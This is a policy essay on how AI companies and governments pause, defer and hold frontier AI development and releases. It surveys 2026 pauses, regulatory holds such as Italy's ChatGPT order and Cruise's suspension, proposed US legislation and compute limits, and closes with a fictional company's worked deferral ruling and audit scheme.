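Some readers doubted that Anthropic had paused at all. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key passage on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risks. One commenter asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would be foolish to give up public trust for such a small gain.

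Those replies are reasonable but do not settle the question. Someone would need to check whether Anthropic had the data, computers and staff ready to begin the run in November. Embedded evaluators might be able to do this. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with these outsiders, who have roughly the access of an employee and can assess its safety practices independently. If they confirmed that the run was ready and that Anthropic held it back, the suspicion would be much weaker.

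Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended slowing down without stopping. He argued that if Anthropic had about an 80% chance of developing powerful AI safely and its rivals had about 60%, it would be unwise for Anthropic to stop alone. The arithmetic is right, but every company can believe it is the careful one, which gives them all a reason to continue. Dearnaley also pointed out that the delay was one of several sacrifices Anthropic was making, which included moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

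Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind these choices. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei admits that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate for superintelligence, so they do not justify speeding up the field. He also observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not.

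The pauses of 2026 partly support both of them. OpenAI paused first, after its own incidents, so Anthropic's example cannot have been the main cause. But once two leading companies have voluntarily stopped work, the others will find it harder to claim that doing so would harm any company too much. Both companies also had other reasons to look careful. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, and public pressure on the industry had been growing for months.

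### What Anthropic could do before January

Anthropic will soon have to decide whether to begin the delayed run. Investors will want a new model, and no published test requires the company to wait longer. The company could still make its decision checkable by publishing a short list of security and alignment measures that must be finished first. It could reserve details that would help an attacker for the embedded evaluators, who would publicly confirm whether each measure was complete.

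The evaluators should report before the run starts, since METR and Redwood's findings came three weeks too late to affect OpenAI's restart. If some measures are unfinished in January, Anthropic should announce a new date and explain what will be different by then. If it goes ahead anyway, it should publish its reasons and the evaluators' objections together. It should also announce the restart on the day it happens, which takes almost no effort and would avoid a repeat of the three weeks of public uncertainty that followed OpenAI's September pause.

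## Government holds on AI systems

Anthropic can begin its delayed training run in January without asking any official, but a company under a government hold has to satisfy the government before it can resume. Since 2023, governments have stopped two chatbots, a fleet of driverless cars and a frontier model. For all but the cars, officials used laws written for other purposes, such as protecting privacy or controlling exports, because few laws yet let them stop an AI system for being dangerous.

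### Italy stops two chatbots

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on it and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT produced false statements about people. The order took effect immediately and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it would do. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT.

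This first order named the faults but not the repairs. The Garante supplied those on 11 April, in a list with dates.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain its use of data, let people object to it and correct or erase false statements, ask users' ages, and change its stated legal basis | 30 April |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May |
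| Put age verification into operation | 30 September |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order. The return was quick because OpenAI had to finish only the items in the first row before release, and these were mostly notices and forms. The deferral ended in conditional permission, which required OpenAI to do the harder work while the service ran.

The Garante left its largest question, whether OpenAI had trained the model lawfully, to an ordinary investigation. That investigation ended in December 2024 with a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI called disproportionate and said it would appeal. A critic could reasonably ask why the authority stopped the service over a fault that it then tolerated for 20 months. The best answer is probably that the hold got users some rights within weeks, and that keeping ChatGPT offline for the whole investigation would have done far more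 harm.

Economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tried to measure the harm from the hold by comparing programmers in Italy with others in Europe, using their activity on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. In a 2023 working paper, they found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get around blocks. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The harm of delay, *D*, is therefore hard to measure even when a stop is sudden and well documented.

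On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days after its request, the Garante barred them from processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. The order set no end date and did not list what the companies had to fix. Such a list would have achieved little while they denied that the Garante had any power over them. The order could affect only DeepSeek's own service, because the company had already published its model for anyone to download.

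South Korea's privacy regulator had more success with DeepSeek, which had appointed a Korean representative and admitted neglecting parts of Korean law. In February 2025, the company accepted the regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads of its app, though existing users kept access. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Setting conditions seems to end a hold quickly only when the company accepts the regulator's authority and wants to return to the market.

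### California suspends Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

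The DMV set no period for the suspension. It told Cruise what steps it had to take to apply for reinstatement but did not list them in its public announcement. Cruise never got the permits back. In December 2024, almost 14 months into the suspension, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Much of what happened to Cruise's service after California's hold was the company's own doing. Two days after the hold began, Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas, where no regulator had suspended it. It still had not resumed rides without a driver in those states when General Motors gave up on the service. General Motors blamed the time and money needed to expand and a more competitive market. Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, kept its California permits throughout.

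The hold probably contributed to Cruise's failure. San Francisco was Cruise's most important market, and Waymo operated there for more than a year without its closest rival. But a company that was still trusted and had its owner's support might have survived the same suspension. The DMV never had to decide whether Cruise's cars had become safe enough, because it had set no review date and Cruise's owner pulled out first. As a result, other developers learned little about what California would have accepted.

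### A frontier model and an export rule

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a frontier model the company had released shortly before. Officials were worried about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In practice, the order forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Anthropic was offering a newer version, Fable 5.2, by November, so the public lost access to that line of models only temporarily.

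Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, since that depends on how serious the vulnerability behind it was. He objects to the method because officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI, some of them legally doubtful, and the company got no due process. An export rule is also a poor way to defer a decision because it regulates who may use a model without leading officials to specify which safeguard would make the model safe enough to return.

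### What existing laws allow

The European Commission has had a more suitable power since 2 August 2026. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it request that providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, comply with their duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

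Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit or review date for a restriction, and no procedure for reopening one. It also sets a lower standard for withdrawing a model than for milder measures. The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request withdrawal whenever that is necessary and appropriate.

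A provider has some ways to end a restriction. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with it before requesting any measures. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, so the company in effect proposes its own release conditions. Under product rules that the Act borrows, the Commission must give its reasons and normally hear the provider first. If urgency prevents a prior hearing, the Commission must hold one as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. After that the restriction continues by default, and a provider with new evidence may have to call on the Commission to reconsider and then sue it for failure to act under EU law.

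American state laws give officials much less power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and describe each new model's risks. It does not let the state stop a release, but it does require companies to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promised to hold back a dangerous model and then released it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. However, a company may promise very little in its framework, and may rewrite it if it publishes the change and its reasons. Bullock points out that xAI complies with the law using a document that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms.

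New York's RAISE Act came closer to creating a hold. As passed in June 2025, it prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The law takes effect in January 2027 and now resembles California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an office to oversee developers. A weakness of the original rule was that the company would have been the first to judge whether its own risk was unreasonable, although a court could later have disagreed.

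One American rule stops AI systems automatically, but only inside the government. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety. An agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it and give affected people a way to appeal. The memo gave agencies a year to put these safeguards in place, and requires them to stop using any high-impact system that lacks them.

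The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must track waivers and reassess them when conditions change significantly, and may revoke them at any time. An agency that does nothing loses the use of its system, which is a sensible default because it gives the agency a strong reason to finish the safeguards. However, the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and people outside the agency have no simple way to contest a waiver.

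### The proposals of 2026

Congress has passed no law designed to let officials stop a frontier model. The main proposals differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

| Proposal | Who starts the hold | What ends it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The risk passes, or 45 or 90 days run out | The model stays in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Presumably the court | The model stays in use |
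| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody; it starts when training ends | 60 to 90 days pass, or longer if an agency extends the wait | Use in AI research begins |
| Amodei's safety thresholds | A federal body | Safety and security catch up | Unclear; it depends on whether going ahead requires approval |
| OpenAI's capability limits | AI companies, by agreement | A company shows that its safeguards are adequate | The limit stays |
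| AI Futures Project's compute limits | The government | The government eases them | The limit stays |

Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* divides ways to slow AI into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. The government would choose the method and decide when to tighten or relax it. The last four rows fit that scheme fairly well, but the first two are emergency powers for a danger that is already close. The Fable 5 order supports his warning about politicians who have no method prepared.

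Bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised in September to make AI regulation a top priority if his party won the majority, which it has since done.

### Emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) emphasises the bill's requirements for audits and incident reports. But Section 8 of the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

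According to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary could first issue a 45-day provisional order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. A final order would last 90 days. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute commentary, adds that renewal requires a fresh finding, that the government bears the burden of proof at an expedited hearing, and that the Secretary must lift the order once the risk has passed. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for one violation over 90 days.

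This is the best-designed hold among the proposals because it names a decision-maker, lasts a short time and requires a new decision. But the order lapses if the Secretary misses the deadline, even if the danger remains. The proposal could instead let the order continue briefly while another official takes over the decision.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies a different gap, which is that nothing would oblige the Secretary to act on a referral about an imminent danger. Only the outside organisations that assess the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to make such referrals. The official who ran the scheme would have no budget and no job protection. The same section would make the Secretary's order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would prevent another improvised order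 like the one against Fable 5, but it would leave no federal alternative if the Secretary did nothing.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make a hold harder to obtain. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would be the only agency able to suspend a model, and that it would have to petition a federal court to do so. It would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

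Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the word "imminent" may exclude the cases where a hold is most useful. In the earlier worked example, an agency should refuse a system with a 5% chance of a flaw that would cause a loss of 25,000 units. A court would probably not call a 5% chance imminent. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word, but it lets the Secretary act first and defend the finding afterwards.

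Safety advocates attacked the draft. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, writing for the news site Transformer, criticised the lack of standards or licences for the evaluators who would check the models. Developers would pay the evaluators, so Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

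Anthropic defended the bill by saying that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the description of the framework in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The framework, published in June, proposed testing modelled on aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse a release that failed, which is a much lower bar than an imminent catastrophe.

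By the end of November, Amodei was asking for more than the October draft would give. He wanted the government to be able to use a defined administrative process to block releases and internal training that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, while the draft would have overridden several kinds of state law. Anthropic had promised to rewrite the part on state law. Until it publishes a new text, lawmakers cannot tell whether Anthropic would still insist on a court and an imminent danger.

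Lifland thinks the government should have the power to put AI systems on hold, but he doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to assess the risks well. He would still rather have the government decide than companies, whose own interests are at stake.

### A legal waiting period

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei's proposed "speed limit" would legally require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days when a model has significantly greater capabilities, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes Anthropic's choice of a shorter wait partly to pressure from competition and investors. It also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with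 AI's help, which explains why Amodei wants to limit this use of new models in particular.

The main criticism is that the wait would achieve too little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Even the longer delay is modest, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

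Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In these results, a 14-day wait gains about 2.6 days per day of waiting, but a 60-day wait gains only 2.1. At the second ratio, gaining a year would take a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, since the ratio seems to fall as the wait grows. An agency could use its discretion to impose a wait that long, but Amodei's proposal does not specify what evidence should lead the agency to lengthen the wait or shorten it again.

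Because the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid it by releasing many small improvements, none of them significant alone. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every small improvement, and he calls that assumption generous. A better rule might compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small improvements would add up.

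A waiting period has the advantage that it can start before anyone has proved a danger. But when it ended, as with Anthropic's wait, the company would be allowed to deploy the model even if nobody had examined it. Congress could fix this by giving each company's internal evaluators a question to answer before the period ends, and by extending the period briefly if their report is late.

### Thresholds for safety and capability

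Amodei wants safety gates that would hold back the most capable models until their safeguards caught up. Johnson reports that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei is also open to limits on the computing power used for research, but prefers pauses because they reward a company for making its technology safer, whereas a fixed limit gives careful and careless developers the same allowance.

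Lifland agrees with the aim but thinks this is the wrong method for now. A safety gate depends on someone judging whether safeguards are adequate, and a company can dispute that judgement as long as the science is unsettled. Anthropic redefined its own threshold for automated research twice within four months, which supports his argument.

Other opponents object to slowing AI at all. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing within hours of its release in September. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it, and Washington dismissed it as a hoax. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals.

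OpenAI has also moved towards limits. Its June 2026 policy proposal included an outside evaluator who could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

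OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is:

exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ]

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a company would need permission to go below the limit. Unlike most safety judgements, perplexity is a number that two laboratories can calculate from the same text and compare.

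Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay above the perplexity floor while using reinforcement learning to make its model far better at, for example, finding software flaws. The limit would push companies towards training whose gains it does not measure. An agreement would probably need several measures, including tests of dangerous abilities, and someone other than the companies to judge the safeguards.

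### Limits on computing power

In August 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the AI Futures Project. They would have the government start with the simplest and move towards the more demanding ones, choosing only one of the middle two:

- a temporary pause, in which companies could use their computing power only to run existing models for customers;
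- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes;
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, perhaps nine;
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

The second option would let a company use at most 5% of its computing power to make models more capable. The third is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period.

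The temporary pause would end when the government had one of the other rules ready. The government can meet this condition through its own work, and conditions of this kind helped end several past moratoria. But the proposal sets no date, so if officials never finished the next rule, the pause could continue by default, as the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function research did.

The fourth option targets the harm most directly, and Lifland and colleagues consider it the ideal if a government could carry it out well. They also warn that subjective risk estimates leave more room for official incompetence or malice. The exact limit would matter because monthly risk accumulates. Their example limit is less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, and a company just under it for a year would impose a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²).

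Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, offer a more concrete plan. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The government would then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing power for this. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the explosive phase of AI progress by about a year. They expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to reach a more durable agreement.

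A computing limit, like England's limit on fracking fluid, is easy to measure but only indirectly related to the harm people fear. A company that finds a more efficient way to train could make a dangerous model within its allowance, so officials would have to keep lowering the cap. Lifland and colleagues would therefore have the government also measure capabilities and adjust the minimum shares in response. The audited disclosures could begin before Congress settles on a cap, because they don't stop anyone's work and officials need to know companies' current computing use to set a sensible limit.

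## A complete ruling, worked through and audited

Congress may take years to settle on a cap, but a company can write a sound deferral without any new law. Suppose Larkfield, a fictional AI company, finds that the misuse filter on its model, Larkfield 3, fails too often. Anthropic paused its general releases over a similar worry, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", as Johnson quotes Amodei. Larkfield also defers its release, but it writes down how the wait will end.

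### The ruling on one page

All names and figures here are fictional, and day 0 is the day Larkfield publishes the ruling.

| Part | Text of the ruling |
|---|---|
| What it holds | General release of Larkfield 3. Employees may keep using the model under the existing monitoring. |
| Why | In the last test, the misuse filter let through 9 of 300 requests for help with a biological weapon. |
| Release conditions | The Ostrey Laboratory, an outside tester, writes 300 fresh requests and keeps them secret. Larkfield releases the model if none of them gets useful help. It refuses release if more than 15 do, or if the filter fails a third test. It may add a condition only on evidence that nobody had on day 0. |
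| Evidence plan | Helen Marsh, head of safeguards, owns the repairs. She has $900,000, half of which goes to the laboratory on day 0 to pay for up to three tests. She publishes an interim report on day 45 and halfway through any extension. |
| Review date | Larkfield decides by day 90. It may extend the hold at most twice, by 90 days each time, and only if it cites new evidence and states what will change. The final decision comes by day 270. |
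| Default at expiry | If a date passes without a decision, the model stays closed and the decision goes to the board. Larkfield publishes the reasons within ten days. The board must permit or refuse within 30 days, and by day 270 at the latest. If it does neither, the answer is a refusal. |
| Who decides | The chief safety officer by day 90, the chief executive by day 180 and the board by day 270. The chief executive must approve the first extension and the board the second. An unanswered request counts as rejected. |

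Marsh repairs the filter, but she doesn't test it or decide whether to release it. Because the ruling allows three tests, a filter that lets through exactly 1% of requests has about a 14% chance of passing at least one. Larkfield could cut that chance to 5% by using about 406 requests in each test. The ruling omits the paid search for general tricks so that it fits on one page. A company worried about expert attackers should add that search.

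The limits on extensions have a precedent in American infrastructure law. The U.S. Code's *Permitting process improvement* sets out part of FAST-41, a programme that gives large projects a public timetable for their federal permits. An agency that wants to finish more than 30 days late must justify this in writing and get approval from the programme's executive director. Extensions may add at most half the original period in total, unless the cause is outside government control or the White House budget director allows more. A budget director who allows more must explain to Congress within five days why the earlier dates were inadequate.

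By that standard Larkfield's ruling is lax, because its extensions can triple the original period. Limiting extensions to half the original period would end the hold on day 135, which leaves little time to repair a filter and test it again. The short first period reasonably excuses Larkfield's longer extensions, but a company whose first period was a year should not get two more years.

Beightel (2023), the programme's director, told agencies in *Requesting Executive Director Authorization to Modify Completion Dates* that he would extend a date a second time only if the problem was "new and unexpected". If he did not answer a request in time, the old date would stand. Larkfield's rule on unanswered requests works the same way. Beightel also wanted requests at least 50 days ahead, which would not suit a 90-day hold because the test results may arrive only ten days before the decision.

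### Three courses of events

In the first course, the repairs work. Marsh reports on day 45 that the new filter is nearly ready, and on day 80 the laboratory reports no failures in 300 requests. The chief safety officer checks that the laboratory tested the same filter that Larkfield plans to ship, then permits the release on day 83. If she has a late worry about requests in Portuguese, she can order a test after release, but she can delay the release over that worry only if evidence for it has appeared since day 0. Larkfield should announce only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, because the test does not show that the model is safe.

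Now suppose the filter fails. On day 80 the laboratory reports four failures, all in cases where the user had spread a question over several messages, because the filter was reading each message separately. On day 84 Marsh explains this to the chief executive, proposes a filter that reads whole conversations and asks for an extension. The chief executive extends the hold to day 180. The laboratory writes 300 more requests and on day 168 reports no failures. The chief executive permits the release four days later. The clean result is unlikely to be luck, because a filter that still let through 4 requests in 300 would have only about a 2% chance of producing it.

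If Marsh had asked only for more time to improve the filter, the chief executive should have said no. The chief safety officer would then have had to refuse the release by day 90. Larkfield could have started again later, but only with a substantially different filter. Otherwise, it could avoid the 270-day limit by issuing one ruling after another.

In the third course of events, the date passes without a decision. The laboratory reports a clean test on day 82, but the chief safety officer resigned on day 78 and nobody has taken over the job. On day 91 the model is still closed and the decision passes to the board. Larkfield has to publish its embarrassing explanation by day 100. The board reads the laboratory's report and permits the release on day 110, so the lapse has delayed the release by 20 days. If the laboratory had not finished, the board would have had no proof that the filter was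 good enough and would have had to refuse by day 120.

Someone still has to notice when day 90 passes. Larkfield should give that job to an employee outside the safety team, such as whoever prepares the board's agenda. Customers and journalists can help, because they know the date too.

### What a government regulator would change

Larkfield wrote the ruling for itself, so its directors could also revoke it. A regulator could enforce the same hold against Larkfield's will, so it would owe the company some protection.

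The regulator should send Larkfield a draft of the ruling with the evidence behind it, and allow perhaps 14 days for a reply before day 0. In an emergency, it could impose the hold immediately and hear the company within 14 days. The hearing should cover the test as well as the danger, since Larkfield may have good reasons to think a particular test would misrepresent its filter.

The regulator would also choose the tester. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. If the regulator also assigned a tester to each case, a company could not pick a lenient one.

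Larkfield should be able to appeal against the hold, an extension or an added condition. The hold would stay in force during the appeal, so the appeal body needs its own short deadline, perhaps 30 days. American law is inconsistent about whether extensions can be challenged. A chemical company can challenge in court an EPA decision to extend the review of its product, but under FAST-41 no court may review the budget director's decision to allow extra extensions.

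Publication is easy to require. Under the EPA's *Notice review period*, a rule on new chemicals, the agency must tell the applicant how long an extension will last and publish the reasons. Extensions may not exceed 90 days in total (EPA, 2014).

That limit has not kept reviews short. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counts 453 new chemicals under review. Of these, 416 are past the 90-day deadline and 307 have waited more than a year. The rule lets a company ask the agency to stop the clock, so the agency may not be to blame for every delay. But if the agency lets the date pass without formally extending it, it may never have to give the reasons that an extension requires. The regulator's version of the ruling therefore needs the clause on missed dates even more than Larkfield's does, with an independent panel in place of the board.

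The hardest part is deciding what rivals must do. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, other developers should be told and should pause related research until they reach certain safety thresholds. This goes too far for a faulty filter, since a rival with a good filter would have to stop because of Larkfield's mistake. But if the regulator holds only Larkfield's model, a person who wants a weapon can try the rival's, and Larkfield loses customers because it looked for the fault. The regulator could instead give every company with a comparable model 60 days to pass a test of the same size and difficulty, and hold any model that fails. It should also warn those companies privately about questions spread over several messages.

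### Signs of drift

An auditor can check whether a deferral is drifting without judging how dangerous the model is. The warning levels below are rough guesses for a 90-day hold, and a longer hold would need different ones.

| Sign | Measure | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Days past the review date | Days since the original date, even if someone has extended it | One, unless a published decision covers the delay |
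| Extensions without new evidence | Extensions whose published reasons cite nothing learned since the last decision | One |
| Conditions added since the start | Release conditions that are missing from the first ruling and rest on no later evidence | One |
| Work done against plan | Work finished, divided by the work due by now | Below 70% |
| Silence from the owner | Days since the owner's last public report or request | More than 60 |

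The auditor should count delays from the original date because a revised schedule can hide them. The FDA does this for studies that companies must carry out after it approves a drug. According to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a study is "delayed" if it is behind its original schedule, even if the company has since proposed new dates. But the FDA drops the label if a later phase gets back on schedule. The auditor should keep a record of the earlier delay, since a hold that has fallen behind schedule may well do so again.

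Comparing finished work with the plan usually gives the earliest warning. If Marsh was due to finish ten repairs by day 45 and has finished six, the figure is 60%, and the chief safety officer learns of the problem six weeks before she has to decide. But the measure is easy to game, because Marsh could do the six easiest repairs first or split one repair into three. The auditor should ask which repair matters most and whether it is finished.

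In the third scenario, none of the five signs would have appeared before day 91, because Marsh and the laboratory were on time and only the person who had to decide was missing. So the auditor should also check every month that each person named in the ruling still holds their job.

Embedded evaluators could do this because they could see the internal plan and compare it with the work, whereas an outsider can usually measure only dates and public reports. Johnson says Anthropic's evaluators come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Amodei adds that a White House accord on superintelligence has called for similar steps across the industry.

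### Two real deferrals scored

Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition and Anthropic's delay in training its next model score very differently as of 5 December 2026.

| Sign | Amazon's moratorium | Anthropic's training delay |
|---|---|---|
| Days past the review date | 2,004 | None; the next check is in January |
| Extensions without new evidence | One | None |
| Conditions added since the start | None, but it began without any | None known |
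| Work done against plan | No plan to measure against | No published plan to measure against |
| Silence from the owner | No known progress report in more than six years | Five days |

Amazon's moratorium triggers an alarm on every audit measure except added conditions, and there is no alarm on that one only because Amazon never set a condition. Anthropic's delay has a clean record mainly because it is five days old, so the same table would be much more informative in February.

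The missing plan matters for Anthropic too. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety work and that more than 100 others are following, but without a plan, an auditor cannot tell from those numbers what share of the work is finished.

Anthropic's pause on general releases is even harder to score. Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had "recently" paused them, so outsiders cannot count the days since it began.

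### A public register of open deferrals

With a public register, anyone could make such a table for every open deferral. If Larkfield had let its date pass in silence, the register might contain this entry on day 100:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is on hold | General release of Larkfield 3 |
| Release condition | No failures in 300 fresh requests; met on day 82 |
| Original review date | Day 90 |
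| Current deadline | Day 120 |
| Extensions | None |
| Missed dates and reasons | Day 90; the chief safety officer's post has been vacant since day 78 |
| Owner and last report | Helen Marsh, day 45 |
| Who must decide now | The board |
| If nobody decides | Refusal |

The test requests and the details of any successful attack would stay out of the register.

FAST-41 already has a register much like this one, the Permitting Dashboard. Federal law requires the dashboard to show each project's timetable, every change to it and the reason for each change. An agency that misses a date must post an explanation and a new date, then report every month until it finishes. In one entry, the dashboard's *Permitting Action Modification History* lists a notice due on 17 November 2025 beside an alternative date of 25 June 2027. Both dates stay on the page, so readers can see the 19-month delay.

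The Permitting Council's *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026) shows mixed results for January to March 2026. Agencies completed 31 of the 41 milestones due and extended the other 10. Of 46 projects with timetables, 23 were running later than first planned, 14 of them by more than a year. The executive director granted all three requests for long extensions, though three are too few to show that approval is automatic. Agencies posted the required project information 97% of the time, but they explained only a quarter of the cases in which they missed a date without properly changing it. Designers of an AI register should expect the same weakness, and could mark a missing explanation as prominently as a missed date.

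The EPA has a simpler register for new chemicals. National Law Review's *EPA Improves Transparency for New Chemicals Review Program under TSCA* (2019) describes a web page where anyone can look up an active case by number or download a list of every active case and its status. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* gives the number of cases completed each month. A small AI regulator could start with a similar list in a spreadsheet and add reasons and owners later.

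The FDA's record of post-approval studies shows that a register that depends on reports from companies can be incomplete. According to the FDA, a 1997 law requires it to publish the studies' progress every year. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 70% of the open studies the FDA had required were on schedule in fiscal year 2024. But the FDA did not receive 101 of the 750 status reports due from companies that year. It also removes a finished study from its website within a year. An AI register should keep closed cases permanently, because researchers will need them to count how many deferrals end in permission, in refusal or without a decision.

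A more basic problem with a voluntary register is that Larkfield's entry would disclose its faulty filter and vacant post to customers and investors, while a rival that released its model without testing the filter would have no entry. A legislature could reduce that unfairness by requiring every large developer to register any hold on a finished model, and to publish its filter's test results whenever it releases a model.
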